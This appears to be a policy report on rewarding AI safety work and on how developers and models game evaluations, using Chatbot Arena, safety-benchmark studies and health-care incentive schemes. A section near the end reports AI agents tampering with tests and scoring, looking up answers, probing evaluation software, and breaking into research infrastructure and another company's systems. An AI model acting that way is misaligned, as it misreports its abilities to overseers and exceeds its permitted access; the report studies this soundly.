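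Rehse and colleagues recognize that developers might tune models to the tests, for instance by teaching a model to avoid certain keywords. They propose having many people attack the model in different ways and others check the results, and they expect the combined score to be hard to game. They would also measure usefulness, so that a model could not win by refusing everything. They suggest measuring it with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and they consider the site difficult to game.

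Rewarding the first developer to reach a pass mark also encourages repeated attempts, because a developer that keeps retaking the test may eventually pass by luck. Limiting attempts would help, as would using a larger test. The first-to-finish rule also affects who chooses to enter.

#### How choice-matching would set the prize

The EU would want each prize to be just large enough to attract serious competitors, but developers have a reason to exaggerate how much they need. Rehse and colleagues propose to deal with this through choice-matching, a survey method that gives people a stake in answering honestly. It would work in four steps:

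1. The EU announces that it will commit significant money, and developers who want to compete register in advance.
2. The EU asks a random selection of them for the smallest prize that would make them try to reach the milestone first. It also asks what they would pay for advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI.
3. Each developer receives an offer of GPUs at the price named by another developer who gave a similar answer about the prize. Ideally, it would have to buy them.
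4. The EU looks at the spread of answers and chooses a prize that would attract enough competitors within its budget.

The method relies on a link between the prize a developer needs and how much it values GPUs. Suppose some developers need a prize of €20 million and value a batch of GPUs at €2 million, while others with more ambitious plans need €50 million and value the same batch at €5 million. A developer that needs €20 million but claims to need €50 million would have to pay €5 million for GPUs it values at €2 million, so it would lose €3 million by exaggerating.

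However, the rule in the brief seems to reward developers for claiming to need less than they do. A developer who needs €50 million but claims to need €20 million would pay only €2 million for GPUs it values at €5 million, gaining €3 million. Its answer might also lower the prize, but not by much if many developers took part.

One fix would be to draw the price at random and use the other developer's valuation only to decide whether the sale goes ahead. If every price from zero to €10 million were equally likely, a developer who values the GPUs at €5 million would gain an average of €1.25 million by answering truthfully. If it lied and the EU matched it with a developer who valued them at €2 million or €8 million, it would gain an average of only €0.8 million.

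Even then, lying would cost a developer just €450,000. A developer with a one-in-four chance of winning would profit on average if its lie raised the prize by €2 million. This is plausible when only a few companies can compete, because each answer then has a large effect on the prize. A small group could also agree to exaggerate, as Rehse and colleagues acknowledge. They accept a rough estimate and would set the prize on the high side if in doubt.

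### Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit rewards a company for spending on safety before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a 25% credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has proposed for developers of the most advanced models. The credit would cover research in eight areas: security, alignment with human values, transparency, governance, data privacy, safety, fairness and human-AI collaboration. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would decide which claims qualify.

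To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before and publish its findings, with redactions where necessary for security. It would also have to maintain a public plan for testing its systems and responding if they became dangerous. A company that owes no tax can't use a credit, so Haykel suggests that developers operating at a loss might receive the credit in cash or sell it.

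Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion in income and $40 million in qualifying research. A 25% credit on that research is $10 million, but Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which the developer would pay no tax. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, or about 5% of its research spending, whereas a true credit would save it $10 million.

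The rule about last year's spending also creates a cliff. If the credit covers all qualifying research, as in the example, a developer that spent $40 million last year would get nothing for spending $40 million again but about $10 million for spending one dollar more. Paying only for the increase would remove the cliff but reward developers for shifting spending between years. A developer that normally spends $40 million a year could spend nothing one year and $80 million the next, and collect $20 million without doing more research overall.

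Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader scheme in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the profits while the public bears the worst risks. Their scheme combines a credit for safety research with incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products. The government would also claw back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety programmes. A clawback ties part of the reward to what happens later, but also gives a company a reason to hide evidence that its system is unsafe.

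#### Would companies relabel capability work?

The obvious way to game a research credit is to describe ordinary product development as safety research. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, an essay for policymakers, says this worry is real and refers to audit mechanisms in the law review article. But he also argues that companies already have enough incentive to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to redirect a modest safety subsidy toward capability research "would be economically irrational", especially since being found out would damage the company's reputation.

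This reasonably answers the fear that companies would spend money meant for safety on something else. It does not address relabelling, in which engineers carry on with the work they had planned, an accountant files some of it under safety, and the credit becomes extra profit. A 25% credit on $40 million of relabelled work pays $10 million. If auditors caught one false claim in five, the claim would be unprofitable only if being caught cost the company more than $50 million.

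Relabelling is a bigger problem when a company spends heavily on capabilities. If it spends 100 times as much on capabilities as on safety, which is within Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's range, relabelling 1% of its capability work doubles its apparent safety research. Much of this relabelling would not even look dishonest. Making a chatbot harder to confuse improves both the product and its safety, and "human-AI collaboration" on Haykel's list could cover a good deal of ordinary product design. Arbel himself notes that safety benchmarks correlate heavily with general capabilities, so an auditor could not tell from a better safety score which kind of work produced it.

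Arbel models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies tax incentives to develop treatments for rare diseases, and hundreds of approved drugs followed. He argues that those companies did not lack money, and that the incentives changed how they spent additional money. He sees the same opportunity at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, by his account, gave it 1% to 2%. But it is much easier to establish that a disease is rare than that a research project is about safety. Regulators must also approve a drug before anyone can sell it, and AI safety research has no comparable check.

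A credit would be harder to abuse if it covered only work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model would resist being shut down. That would exclude some valuable research that also improves products, but companies already have a commercial reason to do it. Haykel's requirement to publish would also help, because outside researchers could judge whether the work had much to do with safety.

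### Contracts and public honours

Arbel uses the term "catalytic regulation" for rewards that steer companies toward safety without forcing them. He thinks such rewards are politically realistic in the United States, where many policymakers see regulation as a handicap in the race with China. He also expects the rewards to lead to practices that courts and regulators could later treat as the standard of reasonable care. Besides research credits, he proposes four rewards that depend on certificates, government decisions or rankings.

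| Reward | What earns it | Who decides | What it is worth | Likely gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for users | Buying a certified AI service | The certifier | Perhaps 10% of the cost of use | Certifying a cautious version, then loosening it in updates |
| AI Safety Charter | Showing leadership in safety | Federal government | Priority for contracts, faster security clearance, simpler compliance, access to government data | Lobbying and selective evidence |
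| Presidential medal | Breakthrough safety research | Federal government | Publicity and easier recruitment | Favouring impressive projects over routine work |
| Public leaderboard | Solving a recognised safety problem first | An independent attestation body | Rank and reputation | Tuning to the problem, or rushing |

The credit for users follows the example of tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign products for American buyers. Developers anywhere would want the certificate if it saved their customers money. But Arbel's certificate would cover properties such as resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system only appears to share its developer's goals. These are harder to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use, which a laboratory can measure with a meter. Arbel concedes that a full set of criteria may not exist yet, and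 would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

The charter could be the most valuable of the four to a company that sells to the government. It is also the vaguest, because "safety leadership" could mean better test results, more published research or a good relationship with the officials who award contracts. Simpler compliance is also a risky reward, since a company that gamed its way into the charter would face fewer checks.

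Arbel also suggests requiring developers to license their patented safety techniques to everyone on fair terms, in return for modest royalties. Developers who invent a safety technique often cannot stop competitors from copying it, so they now have little reason to publish it. Competitors would pay only for techniques they wanted to use, so royalties would be harder to inflate than a score. However, competitors might mostly want techniques that also improve performance.

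#### Can companies game prestige?

Arbel is most optimistic about honours. He argues that "prestige cannot be reliably fabricated", because a company cannot keep faking the technical achievement it needs to top a leaderboard or win other researchers' respect. His main example is the Baldrige award, an American quality-management prize that carries no money. A NIST-commissioned analysis estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs, mostly from improvements that companies made while pursuing it. He also cites a workplace-safety recognition scheme whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average.

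These figures concern whether honours motivate companies, but a company that strongly wants to win an honour also has a motive to cheat. Hospitals gamed the English health targets that Bevan and Hood studied, where reputation was one of the rewards.

The claim is weakest for the leaderboard. Ranks are based on scores, and the same ways of gaming a score work whether the prize is fame or money. Because safety benchmarks track capabilities, the company with the most powerful model might rank first without having done much for safety. Arbel notes that AI companies already advertise their leaderboard positions to recruits, so the stakes would be high from the start. A leaderboard that credits whoever solves a problem first would also favour speed over careful checking.

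Arbel's argument is stronger when it relies on the respect of other researchers. Experts who can read a paper, repeat its experiments and use its methods are hard to fool for long, and his medal would require winners to publish some of their safety practices or tools. With only about three winners a year, the judges could examine each one closely. A company could still lobby for the medal, or neglect dull but necessary work in favour of research that would look impressive at a White House ceremony. It could also win for one excellent paper while its products remain unsafe.

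## How have AI evaluations been gamed so far?

The best-documented gaming of an AI evaluation took place on Chatbot Arena, the public website that Rehse and colleagues considered difficult to game and wanted to use as a check on usefulness. The site measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe the model is, and a high rank brings publicity rather than a payment. Developers still care about their rank, and the dispute over how some of them achieved it shows how hard it can be to distinguish gaming from ordinary product development.

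### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The site's operator, LMArena, uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert visitors' votes on pairs of answers into scores. Each AI model is assigned a strength π, and the chance that model i beats model j is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A model that leads another by 100 points on the site's scale should beat it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million LMArena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, and that LMArena did not require them to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4, or 43 counting tests on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard, the small company Reka one, and academic laboratories none.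 According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 private versions then released one that ranked second.

Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The team never saw the private versions' scores, so it established that Meta ran the tests but only inferred that Meta released the top scorer. The inference is reasonable, since a developer with 27 scores is unlikely to ignore them.

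Reporting only the highest of several scores inflates the result even when every version is equally good, as in the earlier example of the chatbot tested twenty times. Suppose a developer submits several copies of one model whose true score is 1,200. The table shows how high the best score would be on average if luck in the voting spreads the scores along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 or 5 points.

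| Identical copies tested | Average best score (luck of 10 points) | Average best score (luck of 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,203 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 1,208 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 1,210 |
| 50 | 1,222 | 1,211 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the site's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct. The margins were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to the table's middle column, and two identical copies would then differ by about 11 points on average. But a developer can exploit noise alone by submitting two copies and keeping the higher score.

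The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objects that these gains depend entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the right-hand column. The reply adds that the gain fades as people vote on the released model. For example, half of the lucky excess disappears if the model collects as many new votes as it had before release.

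LMArena also argues that large gains come from real differences between versions, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top version will then score about 45 points above the average version, with about 36 points from real differences and 9 from luck. However, those 36 points reflect an advantage in winning votes on Chatbot Arena, which may not be an advantage anywhere else.

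### A customised Llama 4

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in LMArena that it had customised to appeal to voters, not the model it released to the public, according to an LMArena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of this version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena tested the standard version, it ranked below several older competitors. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* puts it in 32nd place.

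Meta had not clearly broken a rule. LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta did not explain that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. LMArena changed its policy and said Meta should have made this clearer.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving on bad terms, so his account warrants some caution, but it fits what LMArena found.

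The clearest case of gaming by a developer is Meta's, which got a high rank for a model that the public could not use. The case bears on Arbel's claim that companies cannot reliably fake prestige. Meta lost the benefit within days because anyone could test the model it had released. A developer that sells access to a system without releasing it, and can change the system at any time, would be harder to catch.

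### Unequal access to the questions

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers could learn much more than others about what visitors ask. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The site showed some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka. Private versions widened the gap because each one brought its developer additional questions.

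To measure the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Chatbot Arena data making up none, 30% or 70% of the training material. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The copies beat a rival model from Meta in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests respectively. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%), so the copies had mostly learned to give the kind of answers favored on Chatbot Arena. Repeated questions probably helped, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

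LMArena replied that ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, is not the same as its live site, where people vote. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings agree almost perfectly with the site's, but that agreement might not hold for a model trained on the site's data. Their experiment demonstrates an opportunity for gaming but does not prove that OpenAI or Google trained on the data to raise their scores.

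LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Its September 2025 policy still allows every developer to test several versions and withdraw them, but it marks a pre-release score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The fresh votes correct for luck, but the scores of the withdrawn versions remain hidden. Willison argues that hiding them encourages developers to game the site and deprives the public of useful information about how well each company builds models.

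### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer may not need to tune a model to a safety test to raise its score if the score goes up whenever the model becomes more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single capability score for each model. That score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means there is no relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

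| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
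| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. Verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks did so. For example, ETHICS and the sycophancy test both seem to be about a model's values, but they are near opposite ends of the table.

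A small difference in how a test computes its score can determine whether the score mostly reflects a model's accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

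Most of this evidence also concerns opportunities for gaming. Ren and colleagues come closest to documenting a case when they criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on one part of a bias benchmark as a measure of safety. The questions in that part contain enough information to determine the answer, so they mainly test reading comprehension, and the benchmark's creators had included them for comparison. Ren and colleagues call DeepMind's use of these results a mistake rather than a deception.

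A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with general capabilities. A medical chatbot that makes fewer factual errors is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But a government that pays for a higher TruthfulQA score might wrongly credit the reward with an improvement that would have happened without it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark.

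The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies a similar check to safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. Among 21 models, the correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment was −0.45. Adding 19 newer models weakened it to −0.16, although the uncertainty range still included the earlier figure. Models from different companies also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that some agent tests measure more than capability, but the paper does not replicate the 2024 results benchmark by benchmark. It also found that 11 of 22 models refused every request on one jailbreak test, so a reward tied to such a test would give the developers of those models nothing to improve.

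### Results with and without safeguards

Developers can also mislead by choosing which true results to publish. They can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it can do, or afterwards, to learn what a user could get from it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers need both results. A test before safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be if someone removed them, for example by stealing the model, but not whether the safeguards work. A test afterwards may find few harmful answers either because the safeguards are strong or because the model does not know enough to be dangerous.

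Suppose a model can correctly answer 140 of 200 questions about dangerous chemistry, but its safeguards make it refuse 60% of questions at random. It will answer about 80 and get about 56 right, for a score of 28%. A report that gives only this score makes the model seem fairly weak at dangerous chemistry, even though it would score 70% for anyone who defeats the safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with harmless-looking chemistry questions. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

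| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Under 15% |

The knowledge test alone does not distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, and the test of dangerous requests alone does not distinguish o1 from Gemini. A developer that could choose which score to report would pick the one that made its model look better.

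By July 2025, according to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI had published evaluation results for o1 from both before and after adding safeguards. Anthropic had published only results from before safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only results from after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta had published little more than a statement that it had not found Llama 3.1 to meaningfully help malicious users, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model. These gaps left readers poorly informed, but nobody has shown that the companies left out results to look safer. They may have had different ideas of what a safety evaluation is for.

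A reporting standard would give developers less choice about what to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, with examples of what a very good report would contain. The standard calls for enough detail for outsiders to judge whether a test was rigorous, which many reports lack. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing reports, and readers can use it to assess them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, notes that several developers already share many details privately with national AI safety institutes. A government offering a reward might therefore see more than the public does, if the institute is allowed to pass the details on.

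### When the AI model does the cheating

Sometimes the model itself games the test, even though the developer has done nothing wrong. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has collected examples from several evaluators. METR, a non-profit evaluator, saw models tamper with the tests or the scoring. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built tests that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

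*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught AI agents probing evaluation software to see if it would reveal the solution. It also describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation with reduced safeguards, broke into research infrastructure and then into another company's systems. OpenAI identified the pursuit of reward as a contributing factor, so gaming a test can do harm beyond producing a false score.

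Phan and colleagues built CheatBench to measure how often agents cheat. Each task includes a situation in which honest work is clearly expected, a planted clue that leads to a shortcut, and a definition of the act that counts as cheating. For example, an agent might have to use the visible details in a photograph to work out where it was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contains the answer. Trying to use the clue counts as cheating, but finding it does not. Nine agents each attempted tasks in ten categories, from mathematical research to board games.

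The agents' average cheating rates across ten categories ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47%. These averages include one category, sycophancy, that instead measures how far an agent shifts its estimates to suit the user. Rates also varied widely between tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of games but in every piece of professional office work.

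The figures are sensitive to the set-up. When Phan and colleagues replaced the software that connects Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to its tools with a general-purpose alternative, the model's average rate, excluding sycophancy, rose from 42% to 97%. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions cut cheating sharply. So a developer who could choose the software or the wording could influence much of its score. A low score would also show only that the agent did not take the shortcuts the testers had planted.

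#### Do models behave better when they suspect a test?

A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. Phan and colleagues looked for this by comparing episodes in which an agent said it suspected a test of its honesty with episodes in which it did not. The suspicious agents did not cheat less. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work and then opened the file in its next step.

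This is weak evidence that models treat tests and real work alike. Agents may suspect a test without saying so, and those that do say so may be facing the tasks with the most obvious temptations to cheat. Reminders had a clearer effect. Telling agents not to cheat, or to submit their own work, often reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of the reminders. An evaluation that states the rules may therefore make a model look more honest than it would be in real work where nobody mentions them.

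### False scores that nobody intended

A developer can be rewarded for a false score without knowing it is false. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example, whose true refusal rate is 88%, can recognise half of the 500 requests as test items. If it refuses all of those and 88% of the rest, it will refuse about 470 in total, the same score that honest retraining produced. The developer would get this score without training on the test, hiding a result or choosing a lenient evaluator.

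The developer may accidentally make the problem worse by building several versions of the chatbot and releasing the one with the highest score, which tends to favour versions that are good at recognising tests. Training can have a similar effect. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rewarded honesty in one training run, and the agents learned to earn the reward with excessive disclaimers. They also learned to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned. Anthropic noticed and rolled the run back.

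Rewarding good results weakens a developer's motive to notice cheating. A model that cheats on a test of dangerous capabilities looks more dangerous, so a developer hoping for a low score has good reason to find and correct the error. But if a model scores unexpectedly well on a test of safeguards, the same developer benefits from leaving the result alone. Even developers who never lie would then correct more of the errors that hurt them than of the errors that help them. Competition adds to the pressure because, as CAISI points out, models that follow the intent of the instructions are at a disadvantage when a test has loopholes. A company that trains its model not to exploit loopholes may fall behind a less careful competitor.

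### The missing evidence on government rewards

There is little direct evidence of anyone gaming an AI safety evaluation to obtain a government reward, because such rewards are new. The developers in the cases above were competing for publicity and customers, mostly on tests of capability.

A government reward would add money or legal protection to those motives, but it could also bring penalties for false claims, which might deter a company from submitting a different model from the one it sells. Penalties would do less to deter private testing and selective reporting, because a developer can do both without making a false statement.

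## Should the reward depend on the score or on doing the test properly?

A developer that runs a test twenty times and reports the best run benefits only if a better score earns a bigger reward. A government could remove that benefit by rewarding developers for doing the test properly, whatever the result. Health care and aviation have programmes of both kinds, some decades old, and so far offer better evidence on this choice than AI does.

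### Star ratings for nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, gives nursing homes up to five stars for their health inspections, staffing and quality measures. It publishes the stars on a website where families compare homes, so a better rating can attract residents. For years, the homes reported their own staffing, so a home could try to raise its rating by hiring more nurses or by overstating how many it had.

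CMS made it harder for nursing homes to overstate their staffing by switching to payroll data, since a home that reports a nonexistent nurse now has to falsify her pay records too. According to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026), homes had to submit daily staffing figures from their payroll records starting in 2017, and CMS began publishing staffing measures based on them in spring 2018.

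*Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) used the new records to track about 15,650 homes. Staff provided an average of 3.85 hours of care per resident per day, including 0.66 hours from registered nurses. Staffing was about 17% lower at weekends, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. That works out at roughly 44 minutes of a registered nurse's time per resident on a weekday and 28 minutes on a Saturday or Sunday, a difference that a weekly average would not show.

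These figures do not show how much homes had exaggerated before the change. That would require comparing each home's own claims with its payroll for the same weeks. But homes with more staff also did better on inspections and quality measures, so the staffing figures probably reflect more than good bookkeeping.

Even with accurate records, CMS still had to decide what to count. The staffing stars now depend on turnover as well as average hours. *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* simulates adding a measure of day-to-day variation for 13,641 homes and finds that 21% would get a different staffing rating. *Invisible staffing churn* reports that the turnover measures miss a growing number of short-term workers. *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* (2026) calls the whole star rating unreliable because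 it is hard to tell homes apart by their stars after accounting for the underlying quality measures.

In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to payroll is the computer's log of the test. A buyer with the complete log could see all twenty runs but would still have to judge whether the test covered the right dangers.

### Points for British family doctors

In 2004, the United Kingdom began paying family doctors for meeting targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). *"Mind the gap!"*, an analysis of national data, puts its cost at £1.8 billion a year. A typical practice earned £124.60 per point for up to 1,050 points, or about £131,000 for a perfect score. Practices in England scored higher than NHS Employers, the health service's employers' body, had expected. This could mean that doctors had greatly improved care or that the targets were easy.

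In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of what the payments achieved. Care was already improving before the scheme began in 2004, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the scheme's effect. For the 11 studies with enough data, they projected the earlier trend forward and measured how far actual performance departed from it. They did the same for indicators that later lost their payments, many in 2014, and for Scotland, which ended all QOF payments in 2016.

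The table gives the median change in percentage points, compared with the trend.

| What doctors earned points for | 1 year after payments began | 3 years after they began | 1 year after they stopped | 3 years after they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as screening diabetics' eyes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
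| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

After one year, 74 of 83 indicators were above trend, but after three years only 40 of 72 were. Ho and colleagues caution that the trend is a demanding comparison, because care might not have kept improving at the same pace without the money. Practices that already did well also had little room to improve.

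QOF paid doctors both for carrying out checks and for what the checks found. Paying for checks produced more checks, especially those that needed a separate appointment, while results changed less. Unlike paying only for taking a reading, paying for results also gave doctors a reason to round blood pressure down. Readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and sat at the payment target.

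#### Patients who did not count

Practices could exclude individual patients from the calculation, for example if they refused treatment, did not attend or were already on the maximum dose, as *Differences in the quality of primary medical care for CVD and diabetes* explains. Suppose 70 of a practice's 100 diabetic patients meet a target. If the practice excludes ten of the other 30, its score rises from 70% to 78% although nobody is healthier. Without exclusions, however, doctors would lose money for respecting a patient's refusal.

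*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (2025) reports that practices were slightly more likely to exclude patients who were older or poorer or who had several illnesses, and that excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. Honest exclusions could produce the same pattern, because very sick patients may gain little from a strict target. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* compared practices that stayed in the scheme with practices that left it for an alternative. Those that left excluded fewer patients, and the difference in achievement between the two groups narrowed when excluded patients were counted too. The data could not show whether the exclusions were medically justified.

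An AI developer that removes "faulty items" from its test shrinks the denominator of its score, which can raise the score. A buyer can limit this effect by asking for the score with and without those items, and for a list of reasons for removing them.

#### Unrewarded care and the end of payments

Ho and colleagues found one study that followed 19 indicators that doctors were never paid for. These stayed on trend for a year but were 1.9 points below it after three. The simple tasks among them fell 4.3 points below trend. Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care, and practice staff in several interview studies thought the targets drew attention away from patients' own concerns. But doctors who earned points for advising certain patients to stop smoking also gave more advice to other patients, for whom they earned no points. The displacement that Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted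 seems to have happened, but it was modest.

The scheme's effect on health is harder to establish. By the third year, avoidable hospital admissions for the conditions it covered had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, but other policies also aimed to reduce them. Deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than in comparable countries.

When payments stopped, recorded performance often fell by as much as it had risen, or more. This may mean that money had weakened doctors' own motivation, as the theory of crowding out suggests. But some of the fall may come from missing records, because QOF treated an unrecorded result as a failure. Suppose 80% of patients have their blood pressure under control and a practice records 95% of readings, for a score of 76%. If it records only 80% of readings after the payments end, its score drops to 64%, even though no patient's blood pressure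 has changed. That 12-point drop is about as large as the median fall for results in the table.

British ministers came to believe that they were paying for steady quality rather than improvement, but stopping the payments was also risky. A government that pays for AI safety scores could face the same problem. England has since moved partly toward paying medical practices to take part in quality improvement programmes, regardless of how they perform on the indicators. Ho and colleagues think this might sustain doctors' motivation better but call for more evidence.

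### Six more months on the market

The United States has run a purer test-based reward since 1997. Before then, more than 80% of approved drugs had no specific information about children on their labels, according to the FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration. Doctors prescribed many of them to children anyway. Drug companies had little commercial reason to pay for trials in a small market, so Congress offered them a longer monopoly in return. The U.S. Code's *Pediatric studies of drugs* lays out the procedure:

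1. The FDA decides that information about a drug's use in children may benefit them. It sends the company a written request for particular studies, with a deadline, after an internal committee has reviewed the draft.
2. The company has 180 days to agree and give a starting date, or to decline and give its reasons.
3. The company carries out the studies, using a suitable form of the drug for each age group, and submits the reports.
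4. The FDA has 180 days to accept or reject the reports. It may consider only whether the studies "fairly respond" to the request, follow accepted scientific principles and meet its reporting rules.
5. If the FDA accepts them, it adds six months to the drug's remaining patent and other market protection, and cheaper copies have to wait. It must decide at least nine months before the protection expires.
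6. The label must describe the results, whether the drug works in children, does not work or the studies were inconclusive. The FDA also publishes its scientific reviews.

The company earns the same six months even if the drug fails in children, so the reward gives it no reason to hide a failure. But the company must still satisfy the request, which makes its wording very important.

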